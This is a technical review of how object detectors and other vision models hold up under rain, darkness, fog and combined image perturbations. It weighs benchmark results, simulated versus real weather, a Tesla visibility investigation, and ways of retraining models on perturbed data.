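In *Single-Domain Generalized Object Detection in Urban Scene via Cyclic-Disentangled Self-Distillation*, Wu and Deng (2022) train an object detector only on clear daytime driving images and test it in other conditions. Their Diverse Weather Dataset has five subsets and seven kinds of object, including cars, riders and trucks.

The table compares their detector with a recent one from *GIFT* (2026). The scores are average precision in per cent, and a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half. The image counts come from *Style-Hallucinated Dual Consistency Learning* (2022).

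| Subset | Test images | Wu and Deng, 2022 | *GIFT*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 8,313 | 56.1 | 76.0 |
| Clear night | 26,158 | 36.6 | 63.3 |
| Rainy dusk | 3,501 | 28.2 | 65.9 |
| Rainy night | 2,494 | 16.6 | 49.9 |
| Foggy day | 3,775 | 33.5 | 58.3 |

Rainy night is the hardest condition for both detectors, but the newer one scores three times as high on it. The newer detector keeps 66% of its clear-day score on rainy nights, compared with 30% for the 2022 detector. Most of the improvement seems to come from DINOv2, a large vision network already trained on a very large collection of images. *GIFT* reports that the rainy-night score was already 42.6% with DINOv2 frozen and only the detection part trained. DINOv2's earlier training may have included pictures of wet nights, so the newer detector is probably more familiar with the condition than the task's design suggests.

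Older types of detector have improved much less. *Let Synthetic Data Shine* (2025) reports scores of 40.2% on clear nights and 20.2% on rainy ones. On rainy nights, its detector scored 41.9% for cars but 2.2% for motorbikes. The paper attributes the low motorbike score to the combination of low light, rain and the motorbikes' small, complex shapes.

The relative difficulty of the conditions has changed too. In 2022, rainy dusk was harder than fog or a clear night, but for the *GIFT* detector it is the easiest of the four adverse conditions.

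### Why the scores do not isolate the effect of rain

The *GIFT* detector scores 13.4 points lower on rainy nights than on clear ones, but rain may not explain the whole gap, because the two subsets may also differ in their streets, traffic and object sizes. Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Onion*, found that detectors tested on pixelated photographs performed better on large objects than on small ones, and better with a single object than with many. If drivers keep further apart in the rain, the cars in rainy photographs will appear smaller, and the score could fall even if the rain itself did not impair detection.

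The subsets also differ in glare. *Language-Driven Dual Style Mixing for Single-Domain Generalized Object Detection* (2025) reports that the camera in the rainy-night subset faces high-beam headlights, which overexpose the image and wipe out detail. A wet road may make this worse, but the same headlights would also degrade a photograph taken on a dry night. *Multi-Modal Guided Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2026) reports that the foggy subset mixes real photographs with simulated fog on Cityscapes street scenes, and that the camera parameters vary.

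At least some of the rain in the rainy subsets is artificial. The subsets come from Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021), *Vector-Decomposed Disentanglement for Domain-Invariant Object Detection*, who selected images from BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving videos, and rendered the rainy ones "to enlarge the gap" between training and test conditions. *Multi-Modal Guided Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* describes the rainy-night images as synthesised from clear-night ones. If that is right, each of them has a clear original, and scoring detectors on both versions would isolate the effect of the added rain.

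The dataset also has no rainy-day subset, so it lacks one of the four scores needed to calculate the interaction between night and rain. For the *GIFT* detector, a rainy-day score of 62.6% would mean no interaction under the additive rule, and a score of 59.9% would mean none under the multiplicative rule. A score above 62.6% would make the combination worse than both rules predict, and a score below 59.9% would make it milder than both predict.

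Rainy dusk is a poor substitute because dusk is already dim. If it is used anyway, the *GIFT* detector's result on rainy nights is 3.3 points worse than the additive prediction and 5.0 points worse than the multiplicative one. The 2022 detector's result is 7.9 points better than the additive prediction but 1.8 points worse than the multiplicative one.

BDD100K could probably supply the missing subset, because every image is tagged with the weather and time of day, and about half of the videos show night (*BDD100K*, 2018). The tags need checking, though, since *Object Detection Under Rainy Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that some images tagged as rainy show clear or cloudy weather. An automatic check may not be accurate enough. The BDD100K team's own classifier for weather and scene tags was right only 50% to 60% of the time on average.

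Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on clear-weather images from BDD100K and measured an average precision of 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. They point out that images tagged as rainy often show only a wet road, so even a correct tag can mean very mild rain. Darkness caused a much larger drop, with a detector trained on daytime images scoring 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night. They compared weather and time of day separately, so these results don't include a score for rain at night.

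In *GIFT*'s comparison on the Diverse Weather Dataset, Faster R-CNN's score fell from 56.2% on clear days to 28.0% at rainy dusk. It kept half of its score, compared with 99% on the images that BDD100K tags as rainy. Dusk accounts for some of the difference, and the rendered rain in the Diverse Weather Dataset probably accounts for some of the rest. A single figure for the effect of rain on detectors is therefore hard to interpret unless it comes with the kind of rain, real or rendered.

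### Do simulated perturbations predict real ones?

Simulations are better at predicting which models will be more robust than at predicting how much accuracy a model will lose. The most systematic evidence on the first point is in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021), which measured how far training a classifier on one of 40 simulated perturbations protected it against another. Laugros and colleagues used the results to sort the perturbations into six groups, most of which correspond to a recognisable type of change, such as blurs, lighting changes or colour distortions.

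They then assembled thousands of test sets from the groups, measured how much accuracy 21 classifiers lost on each, and compared these losses with those on five sets of natural images. For test sets of six perturbations, the average correlation was 0.67 when all six came from two groups and 0.72 when each came from a different group. With three from each group, it rose to 0.75, compared with 0.70 or less for ImageNet-C and its companion ImageNet-P. In test sets of 12 perturbations, the correlation fell from 0.74 with two from each group to 0.68 when the perturbations were spread very unevenly across the groups.

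A correlation of 0.75 accounts for about 56% of the variation between models, so it is useful for ranking them, but individual models can still differ considerably from the trend. The five natural sets contain sketches, artworks, objects in unusual positions, a repeat of the original ImageNet collection, and photographs chosen because ResNet-50 had misclassified them. None of the sets consists of bad-weather photographs.

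Laugros and colleagues suggest that varied test sets predict better because natural changes usually alter many features at once. They applied each perturbation separately and averaged the results, so their experiment supports testing many kinds of perturbation but does not show whether stacking them would raise the correlation further.

The evidence on the size of losses is weaker. Michaelis and colleagues improved Faster R-CNN by adding copies of the training images repainted in the textures of artworks, but the gains were much larger in simulations than on real photographs. On Cityscapes images with simulated perturbations, average precision rose 41%, from 12.2 to 17.2. The detector also gained 40% in the densest fog they tested, which was simulated too. On real BDD100K photographs, the gain was about 1% in rain, 3% in snow and 5% at night.

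*GIFT* compares three ways of fine-tuning DINOv2, using the same kind of detector on simulated perturbations of Cityscapes and on the Diverse Weather Dataset:

| Method | Cityscapes, simulated perturbations | Diverse Weather, four adverse subsets |
|---|---|---|
| SoMA | 34.2 | 35.6 |
| Cauvis | 35.6 | 54.1 |
| *GIFT* | 43.5 | 57.0 |

The methods rank in the same order on both tests, but SoMA scores 1.4 points below Cauvis on one and 18.5 points below it on the other. Much of the larger gap has little to do with bad weather, because SoMA was already 23 points behind Cauvis on clear days.

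How much a perturbation changes the pixels is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Across the 15 standard perturbations, Michaelis and colleagues found a positive correlation of 0.45 between pixel change and the share of performance that Faster R-CNN kept, meaning that larger changes tended to do less damage. Fog and brightness alter every pixel but preserve local structure such as edges, whereas impulse noise alters only a few pixels and does great harm. A measure of perceived image similarity was hardly better, with a correlation of 0.48. Adding up the pixel changes from fog and noise would therefore give a poor estimate of their combined harm.

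Some simulations now model how conditions affect each other. For night rain, *Rethinking Nighttime Image Deraining via Learnable Color Space Transformation* multiplies the rain layer by the local brightness of the background, then halves the result where the scene is very dark or so bright that the lamp would drown out the rain. A streak that would add 0.4 to the brightness under a uniform model adds 0.24 where the background brightness is 0.6. Where the background is 0.05, the streak adds only 0.01, if that background counts as very dark. The dataset has 11,200 simulated pairs, plus 512 images captured in real rain that can be used to check the simulation.

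### Real weather in matched pairs

Comparing photographs of the same scene with and without rain would remove most of the differences between drives. Pathak and colleagues describe such pairs, with the labels needed for detection, as "nearly impossible to find". In *WeatherBench*, Guan, Song and colleagues (2025) came close to producing them by using rain, snow and haze machines outdoors. They fixed a camera on a tripod and photographed each scene before, during and after spraying, leaving haze until last because it takes the longest to clear.

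The team worked under overcast skies with almost no wind, and avoided scenes with moving objects. They cleaned the lens between stages and matched small patches of each scene to find the best-aligned clean image. They kept 42,002 of 50,000 pairs, taken by day and at night.

Each scene contains one kind of weather at a time, so none combines rain or snow with haze. The night pairs do combine weather with darkness. Because both images in a pair are dark, comparing them measures the effect of rain at night, which the Diverse Weather Dataset cannot measure.

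Guan and colleagues used the pairs to test image restoration and did not report detection scores. The method with the best average reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 35.1 decibels for rain, 30.0 for snow and 24.4 for haze. These figures combine day and night, so they do not show whether rain is harder to remove in the dark.

The images could support a detection test if someone labelled the parked cars. Running one detector on the clear and rainy versions of each scene would show how much rain lowers its score by day and at night. The difference between those two drops is the additive interaction. The day and night scenes would have to be reasonably similar, but the effect of rain would always be measured by comparing clear and rainy versions of the same scene.

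Machine-made weather also has limits. A sprayer presumably wets only part of a street, whereas real rain fills the air to the horizon. At night, the team placed the camera near lamps to make the streaks more visible, so their photographs probably show more rain than an average night photograph. The scenes also lack the moving traffic and pedestrians that a car most needs to detect.

### A simulated dusk that broke a detector

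In *Adaptive Low-Light Enhancement for Road Anomaly Detection*, Eje, Kolade and colleagues (2026) studied how well detectors find potholes and speed bumps in the dark, in rain and in the Harmattan, a seasonal dust haze from the Sahara. They first simulated dusk by shifting the brightness of images with a standard software tool. The average precision of YOLOv8n, a small and fast detector, fell from 0.88 to 0.056.

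They blamed unrealistic brightness artefacts and built their own simulation, which raises each pixel's brightness to a power and adds noise that depends on the signal. The same detector scored 0.855 on this version of dusk. The first simulation would have suggested that the detector was useless at dusk, whereas the second suggests that its performance barely drops.

Clipping may explain part of the collapse. Suppose a pothole has a brightness of 0.10 and the tarmac around it 0.13. Subtracting 0.13 from every pixel makes both black, because negative values are clipped to 0, and the pothole disappears. Raising the original values to the power 1.6, the setting that Eje and colleagues used for dusk, gives 0.025 and 0.038, so the pothole is still darker than the road.

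The new simulation could be wrong as well, since the team had no photographs of real Nigerian nights or dust haze to compare it with. Its results for rain depend strongly on the settings. With 400 short streaks per image, four detectors kept 90% to 100% of their scores on clean images. With 700 slightly longer streaks, they kept only 24% to 31%, less than under any lighting condition alone. In dust haze, they kept 50% to 70%.

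Eje and colleagues tested lighting and weather separately and left their combination for future work. At night, the four detectors kept 64% to 70% of their clean scores. The multiplicative rule would predict that they keep roughly 15% to 22% on a night with heavy rain. All the lighting settings combine darkness with noise, and the most severe also adds motion blur. But the study gives no separate scores for darkness, noise and blur, so its results cannot show how these three interact either.

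The study also tested brightening every image with a neural network, a remedy that could do harm when conditions combine. At dusk it lowered the detectors' scores by 16% to 31%, because the images were already bright enough. The team therefore added a rule based on average brightness, which leaves bright frames unchanged, brightens dim ones moderately, and removes noise from the darkest before brightening them strongly. For RT-DETR, the most robust of the four detectors, the score at dusk was 0.861 with no brightening, 0.722 with every image brightened, and 0.847 with the rule.

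This rule could fail in haze, which makes an image brighter but not clearer. In the team's tests, the brightening network turned hazy images completely white. On a dusty night under street lamps, the haze might raise the average brightness enough for the rule to classify a dark scene as well lit. Testing darkness and dust separately would not reveal this error.

### Crashes in reduced visibility

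In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into crashes in reduced visibility involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that requires supervision. The investigation initially covered about 2.4 million cars and four crashes, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. A separate investigation from October 2025 concerns traffic violations such as running red lights.

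The visibility investigation has since moved to an engineering analysis, the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relays reporting by the US site Electrek, says the investigation covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal and another causing an injury. Sun glare, fog or airborne dust had impaired the cameras in these crashes.

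On 2 July 2026, the agency sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due by 12 August. One was for everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla announced in 2021 that it was removing the forward radar from two of its models and relying on cameras. The agency believes the document may show what the company knew about the weaknesses of that approach. On 5 December 2026, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) still described the investigation as under way, with the same number of cars and crashes. That article is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence of the current status.

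The crash records show that cars have crashed on public roads in these conditions while the system was in use. Testers can also use them to reproduce particular scenes, including the position of the sun or the density of the dust if the car recorded them. An investigator who can replay the camera images could remove the glare in software and check whether the system then detects the obstacle.

The number of crashes is much less informative. The increase from four to nine does not show that the system got worse, because more cars have used it and more time has passed. To calculate a crash rate, we would need the distance driven with the system on in glare, fog and dust. To compare the system fairly with human drivers, we would need the same figures for them.

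The reported description also lists glare, fog and dust as alternatives and does not specify whether any crash involved two of them, such as low sun shining through dust. Suppose three of the nine crashes involved both glare and dust. Even if investigators knew the exact distance driven in those conditions, a count of three is statistically compatible with an expected number anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. The crash rate for the combination would therefore be uncertain by a factor of about 14 and of little use for calculating an interaction.

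Crashes depend on the driver as well as the cameras. The driver may notice the danger and brake, and the warning affects how likely that is. The agency is also examining Tesla's 2024 change to the alert for degraded performance, which turned it from red to yellow and removed its sound. If the cameras fail in dust and glare but the driver takes over in time, no crash is recorded. Logs of every takeover, with the weather, the light and the distance driven in each condition, would be far more useful for studying combined conditions than a list of nine crashes.

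## Using compound test sets to improve data and models

If a detector misses pedestrians on wet nights, the obvious fix is to train it on pictures of wet nights. Developers can collect these or generate them in software, often with the program that produced the test images. This training will almost certainly raise the detector's score on that test. Developers have to keep some scenes and some combinations of conditions out of training to measure how much of the improvement carries over to other streets and other kinds of bad weather.

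### The improvement loop

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Test the model on clean images, single perturbations and combinations, using the same scenes throughout.
2. Locate the combinations that score below an acceptable level, or below what their parts predict, and test the worst ones again on new images.
3. Collect photographs taken in those conditions, or add the perturbations to clean training images, which already have labels.
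4. Retrain the model on a mixture of the new images and the old ones.
5. Test the old and the new model on scenes and combinations that played no part in training.

Held-out scenes should come from different drives, not from the same recording as in the DeepTest retraining on fog and rain.

When some combinations are held out for testing, each perturbation in them should still appear in training. Otherwise, a model may fail on dark, rainy images only because its training data had no rain. Dim light, rain, blur and noise form six pairs. A developer can hold out dim light with rain and blur with noise, and train on the other four pairs. Every perturbation then appears in two training pairs, and only the pairings are new in the test.

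Suppose a detector finds 40% of pedestrians under every pair before retraining, and these shares afterwards:

| | Pairs used in training | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes used in training | 85% | 60% |
| Held-out scenes | 70% | 48% |

The same retraining could support a claim of a 45-point gain or an 8-point gain, depending on the test. On held-out scenes, 22 points of the gain appear only when the test uses the same pairs as training. Those 22 points are useful if the car will mostly meet those pairs and if real rain looks like the simulated rain. They are little evidence of how the model will handle any other combination.

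A model can also learn regularities introduced by the software that generates the images. The software may reuse a small set of rain patterns, as Kim and Cho found in CDD-11, or always add noise before haze. A retrained model can recognise these regularities in the test, but they will not help it on a real road. The retest should therefore include real photographs or images generated by different software.

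Choosing the worst combinations also makes a model appear to improve when it is retested. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 60% on each of 105 pairs, and the tester measures each pair on 500 images. The lowest score will be about 54.5% by chance. On new images, that pair will score about 60% on average, a gain of 5.5 points without any training. Running the old model on the new images too shows how much of the improvement comes from this selection.

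### Training on two perturbations at once

Dai and Berleant (2021), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, compared training on pairs of perturbations with training on single ones. They perturbed small photographs from CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, rotation, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. They paired salt-and-pepper noise with each of the other two, applying each pair in both orders. The noise had strengths of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, and the rotations were 30 or 60 degrees in either direction.

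This produced 69 test sets of 500 images each, one clean and 68 perturbed. The settings allow 42 different ordered pairs but only ten single perturbations, so some of the 68 sets presumably repeat a condition.

They made nine training sets of 500 images, none of which appeared in the tests. One set was clean and four had a single perturbation: salt-and-pepper noise, Gaussian noise, or a rotation of 30 degrees to the left or right. The other four had two perturbations: the two kinds of noise in either order, or salt-and-pepper noise followed by one of the rotations. They fine-tuned three pretrained classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet-50 and VGG-19) on each set, which gave 27 networks, and ran each network on all 69 test sets.

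They summarised each network by its mean accuracy over the test sets and by the coefficient of variation (CV) of its 69 scores, which is low when accuracy changes little across conditions. Averaged over the three classifiers, the CV was 2.94% after clean training, 1.82% after training on single perturbations and 1.42% after training on two. Mean accuracy hardly differed, at 88.31%, 87.10% and 87.36%.

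Two-factor training improves the average result in the worst condition by about 0.6 points over single-factor training, not the 4.81 points Dai and Berleant report. They give 89.57% as both the average minimum and the average maximum for two-factor training, but this is correct only for the maximum. The rows of their table average 85.38% for the minimum, compared with 84.76% for single-factor training. The conference version of their paper contains the same error and gives the gain as 5.37%.

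The comparison between one and two perturbations has a bigger problem. All four two-factor training sets contain salt-and-pepper noise, but only one of the four single-factor sets does. Grouping the rows of the table by type of training separates the two effects:

| Training images | CV (%) | Mean accuracy (%) | Lowest accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.94 | 88.31 | 85.01 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 1.00 | 87.48 | 85.88 |
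| Gaussian noise | 1.51 | 87.12 | 84.71 |
| Rotation | 2.40 | 86.90 | 84.22 |
| Both kinds of noise | 1.13 | 87.42 | 85.82 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise and rotation | 1.71 | 87.29 | 84.95 |

Training with salt-and-pepper noise alone did at least as well as training with either type of pair on all three measures. The single-factor average looks worse mainly because half of its training sets contained only rotated images. The results are therefore not good evidence that pairing itself helped. The order of the two kinds of noise in training also made little difference, with a mean accuracy of 87.1% when salt-and-pepper noise came first and 87.7% when Gaussian noise did.

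The averages also hide opposite results for different classifiers. Two-factor training raised AlexNet's mean accuracy from 85.3% to 89.2%, but lowered ResNet-50's from 88.6% to 83.1% and VGG-19's from 91.1% to 89.8%. A low coefficient of variation can also mislead. After ResNet-50 was trained on salt-and-pepper noise followed by Gaussian noise, its coefficient was only 0.12%, because all its scores lay between 81.7% and 82.2%. The ResNet-50 trained on clean images had a coefficient of 2.56%, but its lowest score, 85.5%, was higher than the noise-trained network's highest.

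Each network's tests included the condition it had trained on, and no test used a fourth type of perturbation. The results therefore mostly concern familiar types of perturbation at new strengths and in new pairings.

### Chains of augmentations

Developers were stacking image changes in training before they tested on stacks. Augmentation means adding altered copies of the training images, and AugMix, a method from 2019, does this with short random chains of operations. It sends copies of an image through three chains $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$, each with one to three operations, and blends the results with the original $x$:

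$$x' = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,C_i(x).$$

The weights $w_i$ are random and add up to 1, and $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The operations include rotating, shifting and shearing the image and simplifying its colours. AugMix leaves out operations that also appear in ImageNet-C, so that the benchmark still tests unfamiliar perturbations.

Leaving the test corruptions out of training by name may not be enough. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on blends of a single type of operation and tested them on motion blur, which was not used in training. Shifting, shearing and rotating helped considerably, but changing colours did not. A blend of several shifted copies looks much like motion blur, so the networks had in effect trained on images similar to those in the test.

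To measure this resemblance, they used a network trained without special augmentation. For a change $t$, they took the average shift that it causes in the network's internal representation $\hat f$ of an image:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big].$$

They then measured how far a training scheme is from a test perturbation by taking the distance from the perturbation's average shift to the nearest of 100,000 changes sampled from the scheme. They trained a network with each of the 512 possible subsets of nine operations. For 12 of the 15 standard perturbations, the rank correlation between this distance and the test error was above 0.6, so networks generally made fewer errors when their training included a change similar to the test perturbation.

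They then built a harder check. From 30 new perturbations, including ripples, sparkles and unusual noise patterns, they chose the ten least like ImageNet-C and set the severities so that a network with standard training found both benchmarks equally difficult. These are the error rates of ResNet-50 networks in per cent:

| Training | ImageNet-C | Ten dissimilar perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 |
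| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

AugMix kept 5.3 of its 8.9 points of improvement. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, had matched AugMix on ImageNet-C but kept only 1.1 of its 8.8 points. Training on a wide range of changes evidently generalises better than training on a narrow one, though part of the apparent robustness still arose because the training changes resembled the benchmark's.

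Mintun and colleagues recommend dividing perturbation types into training, tuning and test groups that do not resemble each other, just as developers divide images. They tested single perturbations, but the same reasoning applies to combinations. If a model has trained on fog with Gaussian noise, fog with shot noise is too similar to count as a new combination.

### Training a steering network on single perturbations

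Networks might not need to be trained on combinations. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) trained networks that predict a steering angle from a single camera image. They trained the networks on one perturbation at a time and tested them on nine at once: blur, noise, lens distortion, and changes to the red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness values.

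In each round of training, the team found the strength of each perturbation at which the current network did worst. They added the nine resulting sets of images to the clean ones and trained on them all:

$$\max_{\theta}\,\min_{p}\ \mathrm{MA}(\theta, U_p),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $U_p$ for the clean images plus one perturbed set for each type, with strengths $p$. This is adversarial training, but the search only compares a few fixed strengths and needs no gradients. A final stage trains on clean images alone and stops if overall accuracy starts to fall.

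Mean accuracy (MA) is the share of predictions within 1.5, 3, 7.5, 15, 30 and 75 degrees of the correct angle, averaged over the six thresholds. The measure is lenient, because a prediction that is wrong by 10 degrees still scores 50%.

The team tested the networks on clean images, single perturbations, six random mixtures of all nine perturbations, and seven types from ImageNet-C that the networks had not trained on, such as snow and fog. The table gives the average change in mean accuracy on one set of recordings, SullyChen, in percentage points, compared with a network trained only on clean images.

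| Training | Clean | Single | Combined | Unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All single perturbations together | −0.4 | +20.0 | +12.0 | +7.9 |
| AugMix | −5.2 | +15.0 | +15.5 | +8.9 |
| Worst strengths | +0.9 | +20.7 | +17.7 | +9.1 |
| Worst strengths, modified network | +2.1 | +23.9 | +22.1 | +13.8 |

The first two rows are some evidence in favour of stacking. AugMix did worse than plain training on single perturbations when the test had one perturbation, but better when it had nine. The third row is evidence against it, since single perturbations at well-chosen strengths beat AugMix on the combined test as well. The method in the last row also adds an input channel describing the image's spatial frequencies, so its improvement comes partly from the network's design and not only from the training method.

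Results varied a lot between recordings and networks. With recordings from Audi, the average gain on combined perturbations was 62.4 points, against 50.2 for AugMix, and the largest gain on any combination was 87.6. With recordings from Honda and Waymo, the average lead over AugMix was only about one point. Comma.ai's network gained 15.7 points on single perturbations of the Honda images but only 0.7 on combined ones. Training on single perturbations can therefore fail to prepare a network for combined ones, as largely happened with the networks of Mason and colleagues.

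Shen, Zheng and colleagues summarise the transfer from single to combined perturbations in a decoupling ratio:

$$r_d = \frac{\text{mean accuracy on combined perturbations}}{\text{mean accuracy on single perturbations}} = \frac{0.7463}{0.8836} = 0.84 .$$

They describe 0.84 as high, but subtracting the gains in the table shows that the original network scored about 52.5% on combined perturbations and 64.4% on single ones, a ratio of 0.81. The training raised both scores by more than 20 points but barely changed their ratio. The ratio is also a poor measure of interaction, because we would expect nine perturbations to lower the score more than one even if they didn't interact.

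The test scenes were less independent of the training data than the test perturbations were. For SullyChen, the team took five frames a second from a continuous recording and divided them at random among training, tuning and testing. Nearly every test frame is therefore only a fifth of a second from a training frame, so the network was tested on new combinations of perturbations applied to a road it had already seen.

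### Fine-tuning a vision-language model

*SpaceDG* provides 971,090 training questions about 584 rooms that do not appear in its benchmark. Each training question has at most one perturbation, so the training set includes none of the benchmark's six mixtures, although it does include the individual perturbations in them.

After one pass through this data, Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 42.1% to 66.1% on single perturbations. People scored 59.5% on a sample of the same questions. But the model had also improved from 49.1% to 73.2% on clean images, and a comparison in the appendix explains most of the gain:

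| Fine-tuning | Clean | Single perturbations | Six mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 42.1 | 37.0 |
| On clean images | 73.1 | 64.8 | not reported |
| On perturbed images | 73.2 | 66.1 | 62.4 |

Fine-tuning on clean images alone produced 22.7 points of the 24.0-point gain, so the model mainly learned to answer this kind of question about rooms. Training on perturbed images added the other 1.3 points. It helped most with over-exposure (3.2 points) and defocus (2.4), and slightly lowered the scores for haze and low resolution.

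Even this small benefit seems limited to familiar perturbations. The team repeated the fine-tuning four times, each time leaving out one group, such as haze and water droplets, and testing on that group. The scores average 64.9% over the nine types, practically the same as after fine-tuning on clean images. The team describes this as good generalisation to unseen corruptions, but it compares the scores with those of the original model, which had not been fine-tuned on the questions.

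The gain on the mixtures was 25.4 points, close to the 24.1 points gained on clean images, so it may have little to do with robustness. Without a score for the model trained on clean images, we can't tell how much of the gain on the mixtures came from the perturbed training data.

Fine-tuning made the model much better at the task, but mixing perturbations still did extra damage. On average, the mixtures scored 3.8 points lower than their primary perturbations alone before fine-tuning and 3.2 points lower afterwards. For wet-lens motion, which adds blur and low light to water droplets, the gap was 11.7 points before and 11.9 after.

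### Targeted combinations for a robot

Results from Xiao and colleagues support training on the combinations themselves. After their robot tests, they chose scenarios where the controller $\pi_{0.5}$ had performed poorly, generated training examples to match its weaknesses, fine-tuned it and tested it on held-out scenarios. Under one selected combination of perturbations, its R-Score, the percentage of unperturbed performance that remains, rose by 31.8 points. Fine-tuning on data from LIBERO-Plus, the benchmark by Fei and colleagues, raised the score by only 10.9 points. That data contained more successful demonstrations but varied only one factor at a time.

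The 20.9-point difference is weaker support for compound training data than it appears, because the two sets of data also differ in other ways. In summarising the result, Xiao and colleagues say that the test scenarios were held out, but not that the combination of perturbations was. If the targeted data included that combination, the controller was trained on the exact mixture used in the test, while the LIBERO-Plus version was not.

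The single-factor data may also have left out part of the test. LIBERO-Plus varies seven factors, including the camera, the lighting and the arm's starting position, but not the accuracy of the robot's movements. All three combinations in the main evaluation include errors in those movements, called action noise, and the selected combination may have been one of the three. The targeted data also had the advantage of coming from the benchmark's own tasks. Targeted fine-tuning raised the controller's score by 72.4 points on tasks it had not trained on, so familiarity with the benchmark clearly helps a lot.

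A third training set would show how much of the difference comes from practising the tested combination. It would contain other combinations of the same factors, with the same tasks and the same number of demonstrations. With $G$ for the gain from each set,

$$G_{\text{tested}} - G_{\text{single}} = \big(G_{\text{tested}} - G_{\text{other}}\big) + \big(G_{\text{other}} - G_{\text{single}}\big).$$

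The first bracket is the benefit of training on the tested combination, and the second is the benefit of training on combinations in general. If training on other combinations produced a gain of 18 points, for example, 13.8 of the 20.9 points would come from the overlap with the test and 7.1 from the general benefit. The single-factor set would also have to use the same factors and tasks. A fourth set, with no perturbations, would measure the effect of extra training alone, which accounted for almost all of the gain on the room questions.

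Real tests of generalisation to new combinations are still rare. In one such test, on image restoration, PROBE still outperformed an earlier model on combinations missing from its training data, but by a smaller margin.

### What the extra training costs

Training on perturbed images often lowers clean accuracy. In Dai and Berleant's experiment, it fell from an average of 92.7% after training on clean images to 88.4% after training on images with one perturbation and 88.1% with two. Most of that loss came from ResNet-50, and the networks trained on perturbed images were fine-tuned without any clean ones. Adversarial training on composite attacks lowered the clean accuracy of Hsiung and colleagues' ImageNet classifier by 16 points.

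This loss can sometimes be avoided or reduced. Fine-tuning on perturbed rooms did not lower performance on clean ones, and in the steering study, a second stage of training on clean data recovered part of the accuracy lost in the first. On the larger set of Honda recordings, the first stage lowered clean accuracy by 7.4 points. After the second stage, the loss was 2.6 points, and the average gain on combined perturbations had risen slightly, from 47.4 points to 48.6.

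Whether a remaining loss is acceptable depends on how common the bad conditions are. Suppose retraining lowers accuracy by 2 points on clear images and raises it by 20 on dark, rainy ones. Average accuracy improves only if more than one image in 11 is dark and rainy. A developer might accept a lower average if errors on wet nights are more dangerous, but then the retest should measure those errors directly.

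The number of combinations is less of an obstacle in training than in testing. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, and found that the error on impulse noise stayed low unless almost none of the training images contained it. If combinations behave similarly, each needs only a small share of the training set. In a set of a million images, giving each of 105 pairs 5,000 images, or 0.5%, would take up 52.5% of the set. However, the experiment used small images and single perturbations, so a difficult pair could need a larger share.

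Some of the mixtures will be unrealistic, but this matters less in training than in testing, because a network can still learn something useful from an odd image. Solarising, for example, inverts the bright parts of a picture, which no weather does, but Mintun and colleagues found that it made networks more robust to impulse noise. Adding unrelated augmentations usually did little harm as long as a relevant one was also present.

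Mixtures that completely hide a labelled object are more harmful. If darkness, rain and blur have erased a pedestrian who is still labelled, training rewards the detector for reporting pedestrians that are not visible. It may learn to guess from the surroundings, such as by reporting someone at every crossing. Those guesses would often be right on a test set made the same way from similar streets, so the score would rise.

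The fine-tuned room model could have learned some guesses of this kind, because its training questions came from the same templates as the test. It outscores people by 6.6 points on perturbed images. The original model scored 33.5% without any image. Testing the fine-tuned model without images would show how much of its 66.1% score it can get from the questions alone.
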